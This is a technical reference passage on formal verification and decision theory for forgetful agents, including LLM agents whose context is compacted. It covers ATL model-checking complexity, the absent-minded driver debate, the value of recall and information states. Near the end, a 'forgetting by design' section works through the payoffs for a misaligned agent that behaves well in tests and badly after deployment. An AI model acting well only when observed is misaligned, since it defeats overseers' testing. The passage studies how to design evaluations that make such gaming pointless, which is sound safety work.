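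The number of those states is the practical obstacle. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, so engineers usually give the checker a compact description. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of checking relative to the length of that description. By this measure, checking ATL for agents with imperfect information and no recall is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a device that solves problems in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. The paper corrects an earlier classification of the problem as NEXP-complete. Checking subjective ability is just as hard even for formulas about only the next step, whereas checking objective ability for such formulas is in PSPACE.

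Jamroga reports a lower complexity, PSPACE, for compact models that still list each agent's local states, because each strategy is then short. A language-model agent has far too many possible contexts to list, so the result from He and colleagues is more relevant.

The complexity of checking what agents *know* over time follows a different pattern. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) measures a formula by its alternation depth, the number of times nested knowledge operators switch to a different agent, plus one. "The planner knows that it does not know p" has depth 1, and "the planner knows that the executor knows p" has depth 2. If agents have perfect recall, checking a formula takes polynomial memory at depth 1, exponential memory at depth 2 and doubly exponential memory at depth 3, with one more exponential for each further level. These bounds are exact with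 or without synchrony. Adding common knowledge makes the problem undecidable. If agents have no memory, polynomial memory is enough for checking formulas of any depth, even with common knowledge.

The no-learning condition also makes checking much easier. Under synchronous perfect recall, it reduces the complexity to at most PSPACE, even with common knowledge, though few useful agents satisfy it. Checking involves one given model, so extra conditions only remove difficult cases, but deciding validity (whether a formula is true in *every* model of a class) tends to become harder when the class is restricted in this way.

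### Cases that stay decidable

Several restrictions make it possible to check abilities under imperfect information and perfect recall.

If each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in an ATL formula names only one agent, verification is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm can replace the agent's history with the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. This case includes an inbox agent working alone.

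Belardinelli and colleagues note that verification is decidable if the members of each group share everything they observe throughout the run, but that with several such groups, the computation required can outgrow any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that checking ATL* with knowledge operators is 2EXPTIME-complete if all actions are public, meaning that every agent sees every action, as in bridge or battleships. Two histories that an agent cannot tell apart then contain the same actions and can differ only in how they began. A team of AI agents that all see each other's tool calls might meet this condition, but not if a program secretly deletes a file during the run.

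Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, prove that verification is decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, for example when a supervisor sees everything its assistant sees. The order of the strategies in the formula must follow the hierarchy, and knowledge operators may not depend on strategies chosen earlier in the formula. If agents know each other's strategies, constructing strategies that meet a requirement about knowledge is undecidable even in a hierarchy.

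The last three results assume perfect recall, so they may not hold after compaction. For example, a supervisor that reads its assistant's whole transcript and then compacts it may end up knowing less than the assistant.

### How nested formulas forget the past

Even the variant with perfect recall involves a kind of forgetting. Bulling and colleagues illustrate it with a shell game. A shuffler puts a ball into one of two open shells while a guesser watches, then turns the shells over. The guesser wins by picking the shell with the ball.

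At the start, ⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩◇win is true because a guesser with perfect recall remembers where the ball went. But ⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩◇¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩◇win is also true, so the shuffler can take this ability away. The standard semantics evaluates the inner formula using only the state after the shells are turned over. In that state, both positions of the ball look the same to the guesser, who has to start collecting observations again.

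Bulling and colleagues fix this by evaluating each formula at the end of a history, a semantics they call "truly perfect recall". Under it, the shuffler no longer has this power. The two semantics always agree under perfect information and for objective ability. They differ for subjective ability, where each can express properties that the other cannot.

The repaired semantics still lets agents forget their own actions, as the penalty shooter does, because a history records only states. The modeller can again prevent this by storing the last action in the state.

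The standard semantics is not an accurate model of compaction, because its agent forgets wherever the formula contains another ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, whereas a harness compacts when the context is nearly full. An accurate model puts the context into the state and treats it as the agent's current observation. The agent then counts as having no recall in ATL's sense, since its current observation contains all the information it has.

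*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* uses the same technique for agents with bounded memory, and shows that the model can grow exponentially with n when an agent remembers the last n states. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same complexity bounds for bounded memory as for no memory. But a model containing every possible context is usually too large to check, so the modeller has to check a simpler agent and work out what the result implies for the real one.

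### Which verdicts carry over to a compacting agent

Suppose a model checker has shown that an agent with perfect recall can, or cannot, guarantee some goal. Consider a second agent with the same observations and actions, but whose harness compacts its context. Let h be the full record of observations and actions so far, and f(h) the context left after compaction. A strategy σ for the second agent chooses the action σ(f(h)).

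An agent with perfect recall has h, so it can compute f(h) and take the action the compacting agent would take. Every strategy available to the compacting agent is therefore also available to the agent with perfect recall, and leads to the same runs. So if no strategy guarantees the goal with perfect recall, none does with compaction. But an agent may be able to guarantee the goal with perfect recall and not with compaction, because a successful strategy may have to act differently after two histories that f merges, as the doctor's does.

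This is easiest to see for an agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defines such an agent's strategies as those that depend only on the most recent κ rounds, so they are a subset of all strategies.

The loss from limited memory can be small. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) studies strategies that must achieve a goal while keeping a long-run average reward above a threshold. Agents with finite memory can achieve strictly more than agents with none, and agents with perfect recall can achieve strictly more still. But finite memory is enough for every threshold below the best that perfect recall can achieve, and the amount needed grows linearly with the threshold's denominator.

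The argument requires a goal about events in the world. An agent with perfect recall that has read a password knows it for as long as the password stays the same, but a compacting agent can forget it. The result that an agent with perfect recall cannot become ignorant of the password therefore does not carry over to a compacting agent. The direction of the argument also reverses if the forgetful agent's ability appears under a negation. For example, if the voter can prevent coercion by a coercer with perfect recall, she can also prevent coercion by one who forgets.

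When checking a group with perfect recall is undecidable, a modeller can still look for cheaper bounds. If the group cannot guarantee an ATL goal such as ◇φ even with perfect information, which takes polynomial time to check on an explicit model, it cannot do so with less information and memory. In the other direction, the modeller can look for a strategy that uses only text the harness always keeps, such as the latest message. If one works, the compacting agent can use it. The same reasoning applies to other differences between a model and the real system:

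| The model gives | "Cannot" carries over to the real agent | "Can" carries over to the real agent |
|---|---|---|
| the agent more memory, observations or actions | yes | no |
| the agent less memory, or fewer observations or actions | no | yes |
| the environment more possible behaviours | no | yes |
| the environment fewer possible behaviours | yes | no |

### Notes, random summaries and mistaken boundaries

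External notes don't let a compacting agent exceed the limits of perfect recall if they contain only what the agent has observed or done, because an agent with perfect recall already has that information. But a file can also contain information that the agent never received, such as lines that the harness left out of a shortened log. If the agent later searches the full log, it may find a line that perfect recall of its context could not have supplied. The two agents then have different observations, and a finding that an agent with perfect recall cannot achieve a goal carries over to the compacting agent only if the agent with perfect recall could search the log too. The same is true of notes from another agent or an earlier session.

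The argument for guarantees still holds when summaries are random. If the compacting agent reaches its goal whatever the summariser writes, it would also reach it with one fixed summary for each history, and an agent with perfect recall can imitate the agent with fixed summaries.

If a forgetful agent's summaries are random, a fair comparison of winning probabilities must let the agent with perfect recall randomise too. Suppose an agent hides a file in one of two folders, and an opponent who knows its strategy opens one of them. A deterministic agent always loses, however much it remembers, but an agent whose random summaries lead it to each folder half the time wins half the time. If teammates read the same random summary, the comparison team also needs a shared coin toss.

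A mistaken boundary is more serious because it can invalidate the conclusion that an agent cannot achieve something, even when the checking is correct. If the modeller overlooks a memory file, a second agent that repeats old instructions, or a tool that returns more than documented, the real agent has options that the model lacks.

Uncertainty about the environment can also lead to the false conclusion that an agent cannot achieve a goal. Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which match the implementation, from grey-box models, which deliberately leave some details open. A grey-box model may include runs that never happen in reality. For example, if the modeller allows for a mail server that ignores every request, the agent cannot guarantee a tidy inbox in the model, even if the real server always responds.

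Verifying whether an agent can achieve a goal does not require modeling its language model. The verification covers every strategy that the agent's information allows, so a correct negative result also holds for a newer language model in the same harness.

### Why ability does not predict behaviour

"Cannot" in ATL means "cannot guarantee". The robber cannot guarantee that the vault will open, but a random guess opens it half the time. A security engineer who proves ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇leak has therefore shown only that the agent has no sure way to leak a secret. The safety property ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬leak, where ∅ is the empty group, is much stronger. It means that no leak occurs on any path, whatever strategies the agents use, with or without memory.

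Knowing that an agent can achieve something helps just as little in predicting whether it will. After compaction, the inbox agent can still ensure that it never deletes anything without permission by deleting nothing. It has this ability even subjectively, since the strategy works whatever the user said. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment, an agent whose summary had lost the user's instruction did not follow this strategy and deleted ten emails.

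Jamroga traces this gap to a distinction that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew in 1969 between three senses in which a program may be able to reach a goal: some subprogram would achieve it, this fact follows from information in the program's memory, or the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram. The first sense corresponds to objective ability and the second to subjective ability. The third depends on how the program searches, which ATL does not represent.

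An exact limit on what an agent can achieve does not determine what the agent will do. After compaction, an inbox agent that cannot ask the user must sometimes fail in run A or run B, but this does not show whether it will delete mail it should have kept or wait when it should have acted. To find out, the modeller has to replace "some strategy" with the agent's actual protocol and examine the runs it produces. In practice, engineers can only estimate a language model's protocol by running the model.

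## Choosing and predicting actions under imperfect recall

When no strategy guarantees success, the usual standard is to choose the one with the highest expected payoff. With perfect recall, this standard leads to the same actions whether the agent plans everything in advance or decides at each step. With imperfect recall, the actions can differ, so predicting them requires knowing when and how the agent decides.

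### Randomising in advance and at each step

A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan from a probability distribution before the game starts. With a behavioural strategy, the player makes a separate random choice at each move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind, which leads to each ending with the same probability whatever the other players do.

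To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, we look at each information set and the plans that allow the player to reach it. The probability of an action at that set is the share of these plans that choose it, with each plan weighted by its probability. This works under perfect recall because all the nodes in the set follow the same earlier choices by the player, so the same plans allow her to reach each of them. Without perfect recall, different plans may lead to different nodes of the set, in which case the method fails.

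The forgetful penalty shooter does better with a mixed strategy than with a behavioural one. She scores only if her two choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. With a mixed strategy, she can toss a coin to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", and score half the time against any goalkeeper. With a behavioural strategy, her second choice is independent of her first. If she goes left with probability p and then with probability q, she goes left twice with probability pq and right twice with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). A goalkeeper who knows her strategy dives towards the more likely of the two, so she scores with the smaller probability, which is at most 1/4.

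A language model that samples its output afresh on every call is using a behavioural strategy. The harness could give it a mixed strategy by drawing a random number at the start and putting it into every context. That number is a small amount of memory, which is one reason Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their models of forgetful agents.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, show that a player without opponents can gain from randomising only if she is absentminded, meaning that she can meet the same information set twice in one run. If she meets each set at most once, her expected payoff is linear in the probabilities she uses there, so she can give all the probability to one action without lowering that payoff. If she can meet a set twice, an ending may require a different action each time, and she can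 reach it only by randomising.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

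The plan "always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1. Neither ever takes him home, and nor does a mixed strategy that draws one of them in advance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

> 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The driver should therefore plan to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection.

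### A conflict between planning and acting

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so he plans always to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting now would earn him 2 on average and continuing would earn 1, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, because he always knew that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed. If he then realises that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he must conclude that he is there now and should continue after all.

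The conflict remains when he can randomise. If he made the trip many times with p = 2/3, he would reach the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives the first a probability of α = 3/5. Suppose he now considers a new value of p for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff is

> α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

Keeping p = 2/3 gives 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 gives 1.8. But the switch would make his belief wrong, because a driver who continues less often is less likely to have reached the second intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if no other strategy for the rest of the problem looks better, given the beliefs that the original strategy produces. The driver's only time consistent strategy is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff at the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 1.25 he would get by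 tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

A player can be time inconsistent without being absentminded. In the two-stage game from the start of this reference, a player forgets a chance move she once saw and wants to change her plan at x₁, although she never meets an information set twice. Suppose that whenever a chance move separates two nodes of an information set, the player has passed through the same information sets on the way to both. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for players who are not absentminded, a strategy is then optimal exactly when it is time consistent.

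### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can choose only his action there and must take his behaviour at the other as given, while recognising that the same reasoning applies at both.

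Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* sets out the calculation. Let q be the probability that he continues at the other intersection, and p the probability he is choosing for this one. He believes with probability 1/(1 + q) that he is at the first intersection, so his expected payoff is

> [p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q).

As p rises, this changes at the rate (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, he should certainly continue, and if it is above 2/3, he should certainly exit. In both cases he would depart from what he expects of himself. Only at q = 2/3 does he have no reason to. He then believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection, and his two actions are worth the same:

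- **Exit:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- **Continue:** 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The driver therefore gains nothing by departing from the best plan when reconsidering it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this is true of every decision problem with imperfect recall, if the player holds frequency-based beliefs and considers changing only the current action.

Oddly, the driver values the same strategy at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 on the road, because trips that pass both intersections count twice in the frequencies. A companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, *The Forgetful Passenger*, shows that such a change in value can be reasonable. A passenger has a 1/2 chance of ending up at A, 1/4 at B and 1/4 at C. At each intersection she can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if she reaches C. A single ticket bought at the start is worth only $25, less than its price. But a passenger who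 buys at every intersection gains $5 on average, because she buys two tickets on trips that reach the second intersection, where she may still end up at C, and only one on trips that end at A.

If the driver divided each trip's probability among its intersections, as Halpern and Tuttle's rule does for Sleeping Beauty, he would give the first intersection a probability of 2/3 and his valuation would stay at 4/3. But continuing once would be worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he would want to abandon the best plan. The reply of Aumann and colleagues therefore depends on how the driver forms beliefs as well as on what he controls.

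### What remains disputed

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept that this assumption about control removes the conflict, but see no compelling reason to rule out other assumptions. They ask why the driver should treat a change of action as a single event when he may soon face identical circumstances. An argument that persuades him to exit at one intersection should also persuade him at the other.

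In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa argues that the paradox comes from the way the problem is modelled, and that a modeller should never put two nodes of the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an expected payoff of 2 that no single driver can achieve.

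Milano and Perea (2023) continue the dispute in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, arguing that the driver does learn something at an intersection, namely that he has not already taken the first exit. In their model, his choice of p also affects his belief about where he is, and he maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which gives p ≈ 0.53. They show that updating his beliefs this way protects him from a pair of bets, one offered before the trip and one at every intersection, that together guarantee a loss. A commenter on an earlier blog post had found the same formula but objected to maximising it, because it counts the payoff of a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver receives it once.

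| What the driver assumes at an intersection | Probability of continuing | Worth, judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| He controls only this action (Aumann and colleagues) | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He controls this action and later ones, with his beliefs fixed by his old plan (Piccione and Rubinstein's time consistency) | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His choice also changes his beliefs (Milano and Perea) | 0.53 | 1.28 |

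All of them agree that 2/3 is the best plan to make in the bar. Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver should not just remember or recompute that plan and carry it out. Updateless decision theory recommends this, since it chooses a policy from the starting point and does not revise it in the light of later beliefs. Dai admits that the theory is unsatisfying in that it never uses the probability of being at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The dispute therefore matters little to a designer who can fix an agent's policy in advance, but it matters more for predicting an agent that works out what to do afresh in every context.

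The reconciliation also requires indistinguishability to form a partition. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a variant without a partition, in which an agent that reconsiders the best plan no longer chooses it.

### Maximising a polynomial

The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial, as is the expected payoff in every decision problem with imperfect recall. Each ending contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions on the path to it. If the path passes through an information set more than once, the same variable appears repeatedly in the product.

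A modeller can also do the reverse and turn a polynomial into a decision problem. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes an information set with two actions, and its value is the probability of choosing "left". Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. In the branch for 2x²y, the player reaches x's information set twice and y's once, and receives 4 if she always goes left. In the branch for −3xyz, she reaches each variable's information set once and receives −6 if she always goes left. Every other ending gives 0. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each branch half the time.

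Finding the best strategy with imperfect recall is hard in general, because maximising polynomials is. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This holds even with a single information set and a tree three moves deep. It also holds without absentmindedness, for a tree four moves deep with two actions at each information set. No algorithm can even get arbitrarily close to the best payoff in a reasonable time, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

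### Strategies that resist single deviations

Since the best strategy is hard to find, researchers often look for a causal decision theory (CDT) equilibrium instead. This is a strategy that the player cannot improve on by changing her action during a single visit to one information set, while following the strategy everywhere else, including on later visits to the same set. It is called "causal" because it assumes that her present choice does not cause her to choose differently elsewhere. Aumann and colleagues assume the same about the driver.

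Let U be the expected payoff of the strategy, P(h) the probability of reaching node h, and U(ha) the expected payoff after taking action a at h. For an information set I, the player compares her actions by

> Σ P(h) · U(ha), summed over the nodes h in I.

This sum equals the partial derivative of U with respect to the probability of a at I. A CDT equilibrium is therefore a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order. In the driver's calculation, for example, 4 − 6q is the derivative of 4q − 3q², so planning in the bar and choosing on the road lead to the same first-order condition.

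Every best strategy is a CDT equilibrium, but some CDT equilibria are poor strategies. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten her first choice by the time she makes the second. Her payoff is 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 otherwise. Going left twice is an equilibrium because changing either choice alone would reduce her payoff to 0.

A stricter concept, based on evidential decision theory, assumes that a change applies on every visit to the information set. It rules out some bad equilibria in problems with absentmindedness, but not this one, because the player's two choices belong to different information sets. Finding an equilibrium of this stricter kind is also NP-hard. CDT equilibria are easier to approximate. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to improve the payoff, finds an approximate one in time polynomial in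 the inverse of the permitted error. Computing extremely precise ones is still believed to be hard.

### The value of recall

Berker and colleagues measure how much a player loses by forgetting. They define the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it, assuming payoffs are never negative. With perfect recall, the driver can count intersections and get home for a payoff of 4. Without it, his payoff is 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

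In a one-player game, recall can't hurt a player who uses her best strategy, because she can ignore what she remembers. Recall helps only if she is absentminded or the game includes chance events. Otherwise, she can choose a complete plan in advance and follow it to the best outcome without remembering anything.

Absentmindedness can make the value of recall arbitrarily large. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a player must choose L for the first half of n rounds and R for the second half. She gets 1 if she makes no mistakes and 0 otherwise, and she forgets each round immediately. Her best strategy is to choose L or R with equal probability in each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The value of recall is then 2ⁿ, or more than a million for 20 rounds.

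To bound the loss, Berker and colleagues give each ending z an absentmindedness coefficient α(z). At each information set that the path to z visits more than once, an action taken on k of the n visits contributes a factor of (k/n)ᵏ, and α(z) is the product of these factors. A player who uses the actions in these proportions reaches z with probability α(z) if the path has no chance moves. For the driver's home, the coefficient is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In games without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1/α(z*), where z* is the ending with the highest payoff. This bound is 4 for the driver, whose true value of recall is 3.

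Chance moves cause a different loss. Suppose chance picks one of n actions, and the player has to copy it twice. She sees the pick before her first choice, but by her second she has forgotten both the pick and her first choice. She always succeeds with recall but succeeds with probability 1/n without it, so the value of recall is n. More generally, Berker and colleagues define a branching factor β(h) for each chance node h. It is a sum over the outcomes at h, where each outcome contributes the largest branching factor among the chance nodes that follow it, or 1 if none do. The value of recall is at most the largest β(h) if there is no absentmindedness, and at most the largest β(h)/α(z) if there are both chance nodes and absentmindedness. These bounds depend only on the structure of the problem, so a designer can calculate them before deciding on the payoffs.

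When an agent interacts with other players, perfect recall can leave everyone worse off. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an investment bot with her money after a free trial. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, its best strategy is to always behave honestly, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice would not invest, and both would miss out on the profit.

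### A benchmark of 61 problems

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues released the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall. Its 61 problems involve testing an agent in simulation, finding members of hidden groups under privacy rules, or solving randomly generated trees. The largest trees have more than 20 million nodes.

The main comparison was between gradient descent and regret matching. For each action at each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the player's current mixture of actions. On the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Unlike gradient descent, regret matching doesn't require a step size.

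The table shows how often each method came within one millionth of satisfying the conditions for a CDT equilibrium before reaching its time or iteration limit. It also shows how often each method found the highest payoff of any method tested, including ties. RM+ is a variant of regret matching that resets negative regret totals to zero. AMSGrad is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and Gurobi is a commercial program that searches for the global optimum.

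| Method | Converged | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching clearly outperformed ordinary gradient descent. On one simulation problem with about 4 million nodes, the regret matching variant RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. Regret matching's advantage over AMSGrad is less clear. AMSGrad converged most often, but it was helped by using the best of 27 settings for each problem.

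Gurobi finished only on small problems. In the reported cases where it did, the other methods had also found the best strategy. This is encouraging, but the methods can fail. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on an arbitrarily bad equilibrium.

### Forgetting by design

Recall usually helps a lone player, but designers sometimes have good reasons to withhold it, such as privacy. A medical AI system that looks for blood donors may need to ask about HIV status, and people are more likely to answer if it deletes the records of everyone it rejects. The benchmark's privacy problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player remembers her hits but forgets her misses. In exchange for privacy, the agent may waste a turn on a candidate it has already rejected. Similarly, inventors must reveal an idea to get funding but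 risk having it stolen. An agent could evaluate the idea for an investor and then forget it.

Forgetting also makes large games manageable. Poker has too many possible histories to analyse one by one, so programs solve a smaller version in which players forget the less important details, then use the resulting strategy in the full game. Designers choose what the players forget so that the smaller game is easy to solve.

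Testing may depend on forgetting even more. An agent that can tell a simulation from the real world can behave well only while somebody is checking, as Volkswagen's software did in the emissions scandal of 2015. If the agent can't tell the two apart or remember earlier tests, it has to use the same strategy in both. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly after deployment, 1 for acting well, and nothing if it acts badly in a test. Suppose there are always n tests before deployment, and the agent acts well with probability g each time. Its expected payoff is

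> gⁿ(10 − 9g).

The agent does best with g = 5/9 when n = 1, and with g = 20/27 (about 0.74) when n = 2. With nine or more tests, its best strategy is to always act well. If it could count the tests, it would pass all of them, then act badly and collect 10. The calculation assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff and that nothing in its context reveals which situation is real.

### An agent that meets the same summary twice

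Suppose the inbox agent's harness compacts the context twice during one task, and both summaries read "task: clean the inbox". After the first compaction, the user has not approved any deletions, so the agent should send a list of suggestions. The user then approves the list, but the second summary omits the approval. Deleting after the first compaction is worth 0, deleting after the second is worth 4, and never deleting is worth 1. The agent faces the same decision problem as the driver, with deleting in place of exiting.

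If the model always gives the same output for the same input, it either deletes too early or never deletes, so it cannot complete the task correctly, however capable it is. If sending the list keeps leading back to the same summary, the agent will keep sending it. A random number that the harness fixes at the start would not help, because it would be the same on both occasions.

A model that samples its output can sometimes succeed. Let p be the probability that it does not delete when it reads this summary. It deletes too early with probability 1 − p, at the right time with probability p(1 − p), and never with probability p². Its chance of success is therefore at most 1/4. With the best plan, p = 2/3, it succeeds in 2/9 of tasks and deletes too early in 1/3 of them.

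If deleting too early is worth −c instead of 0, the best value of p is (4 + c)/6, which reaches 1 at c = 2. When c is 2 or more, the agent should never delete anything while it has only this summary to go on. An agent that keeps sending the same list may therefore be acting as well as its context allows, but a user who sees only the repetition could mistake this for poor reasoning.

These formulas give the consequences of p, but they do not predict its value. Piccione and Rubinstein and their critics analysed ideal reasoners, and a language model may follow none of their proposals. An engineer can estimate p by running the model many times on the exact summary and counting how often it deletes. The error rate per task again differs from the error rate per call. With p = 2/3, the agent deletes too early in a third of tasks, but in only a fifth of the calls that start from this summary.

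If the agent should delete only the kth time it sees the summary, its best chance of doing so is (k − 1)ᵏ⁻¹/kᵏ. This chance falls as k grows, from 1/4 for k = 2 to about 15% for k = 3 and about 4% for k = 10.

Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids, but a harness can supply one. If it adds the number of compactions so far to each summary, the agent can wait when the count is one and delete when it is two, which raises its expected payoff from 4/3 to 4. This works only because the user in the example always replies between the two compactions. If some users reply later or refuse, the agent cannot infer from the count whether it has permission, so the summary has to include the user's answer.

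## Deciding whether a summary keeps enough information

A compaction counter can fix one ambiguous summary, but a summary of a long task leaves out thousands of details, most of which don't matter. A designer therefore needs a way to tell which omissions are harmless.

An agent with perfect recall can imitate any agent that has only a summary, so perfect recall is enough for acting well, but it is not necessary. Suppose an agent has to archive the first 50 promotional emails it finds and then stop. An agent that keeps only its instruction and the count lacks perfect recall, because many different mailboxes lead to the same count. It does the job as well as an agent that remembers every email.

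### Information states

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider an agent that replaces its full history h with a summary z. At each step the agent computes a new summary from the old one, its latest action u and its new observation y. The summary is an information state if it has two properties:

- **It predicts rewards.** Given the full history, the expected reward of an action depends only on the summary and the action: E[R | h, u] = r(z, u).
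- **It predicts itself.** Given the full history, the probability of each possible next summary depends only on the present summary and the action: P(z′ | h, u) = P(z′ | z, u).

The full history always has both properties. The email count also has them if each new email is equally likely to be promotional regardless of what came before.

An agent loses nothing by acting on an information state, and the proof is short. With one step left, the first property makes the value of each action depend only on z, so histories with the same summary have the same best action and the same value. Now suppose that with n steps left, the best achievable value is some function Vₙ(z) of the summary. With n + 1 steps left, action u is worth

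> r(z, u) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, u) Vₙ(z′), summed over the possible next summaries z′,

where γ is the discount factor. This also depends only on z, so by induction the result holds for a task of any finite length. In an endless task with bounded rewards, discounting makes everything after step n worth less and less as n grows, so the result holds there too.

The second property can be hard to check directly. The agent computes its next summary from the current summary z, the action u and the new observation y, so the property holds if z predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. An engineer can test this on recorded runs by comparing predictions from the summary with predictions from the full history.

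The two properties are sufficient for acting well, but not necessary. If waiting is the best action after every history, an agent with an empty summary can act optimally by always waiting, even if that summary predicts its rewards badly.

### The belief state

In a POMDP, the standard information state is the agent's belief, also called the belief state. It predicts rewards, because an action's expected reward is the average of its rewards in each state, weighted by the belief. It also predicts the next observation, which determines the next belief. In the earlier backup example, the agent ended with a probability of 0.93 that the backup existed. If only the backup matters and the tool's future errors are independent of its past ones, any other history that leads to 0.93 calls for the same action.

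Sinha and Mahajan point out that computing the belief state requires an accurate model of the world, which a learning agent doesn't have, and that updating it can take a great deal of computation even with such a model. For a language-model agent, a state of the world would have to include the contents of every file and the user's intentions, so nobody could list the probability of every possible state.

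Some tasks have much smaller information states. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) defines a similar notion, a state that must determine the available actions, the probabilities of the next observation, the losses and its own update. Such a state need not be a belief about the world. The email count, for example, contains no estimate of anything hidden.

### What goes wrong without the two properties

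An agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent observations usually lacks an information state. If a user's instruction has left the window but still affects the rewards, the window's contents are no longer enough to predict those rewards. Three familiar planning rules can then fail.

First, the best action for a given summary may change over time. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent moves along a row of cells, many of which look the same. The right action in a cell gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that counts its steps can follow a fixed schedule of actions without mistakes and earn a total of 10 if γ = 0.9. An agent that uses a deterministic rule that never changes and depends only on what it sees earns about 4 at best. Adding a step number to the summary removes this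 loss.

Second, randomising can help, as it does for the absent-minded driver. Sinha and Mahajan prove that it cannot help if the agent's rule may depend on the time. For example, a driver with a clock can continue at the first intersection and exit at the second.

Third, the meaning of a summary can depend on the agent's own strategy, as the driver's belief about his location does. When the summary reads "task: clean the inbox", an agent that usually asks for permission before its context fills up is more likely to have received it than an agent that never asks. Sinha and Mahajan show that Q-learning, a common learning method, can therefore settle on different estimates depending on how the agent behaved during training. An engineer who measures the consequences of acting on a summary should measure them again after changing the agent's behaviour.

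### Approximate information states

Few real summaries predict rewards and their own next value exactly. Sinha and Mahajan call a summary an approximate information state if its reward predictions are never wrong by more than ε and its predictions of the next summary are never wrong by more than δ. If the agent plans as though these predictions were exact, its expected total reward falls short of the best achievable with the full history by at most

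> 2/(1 − γ) · [ε + γ · δ · ρ(V)].

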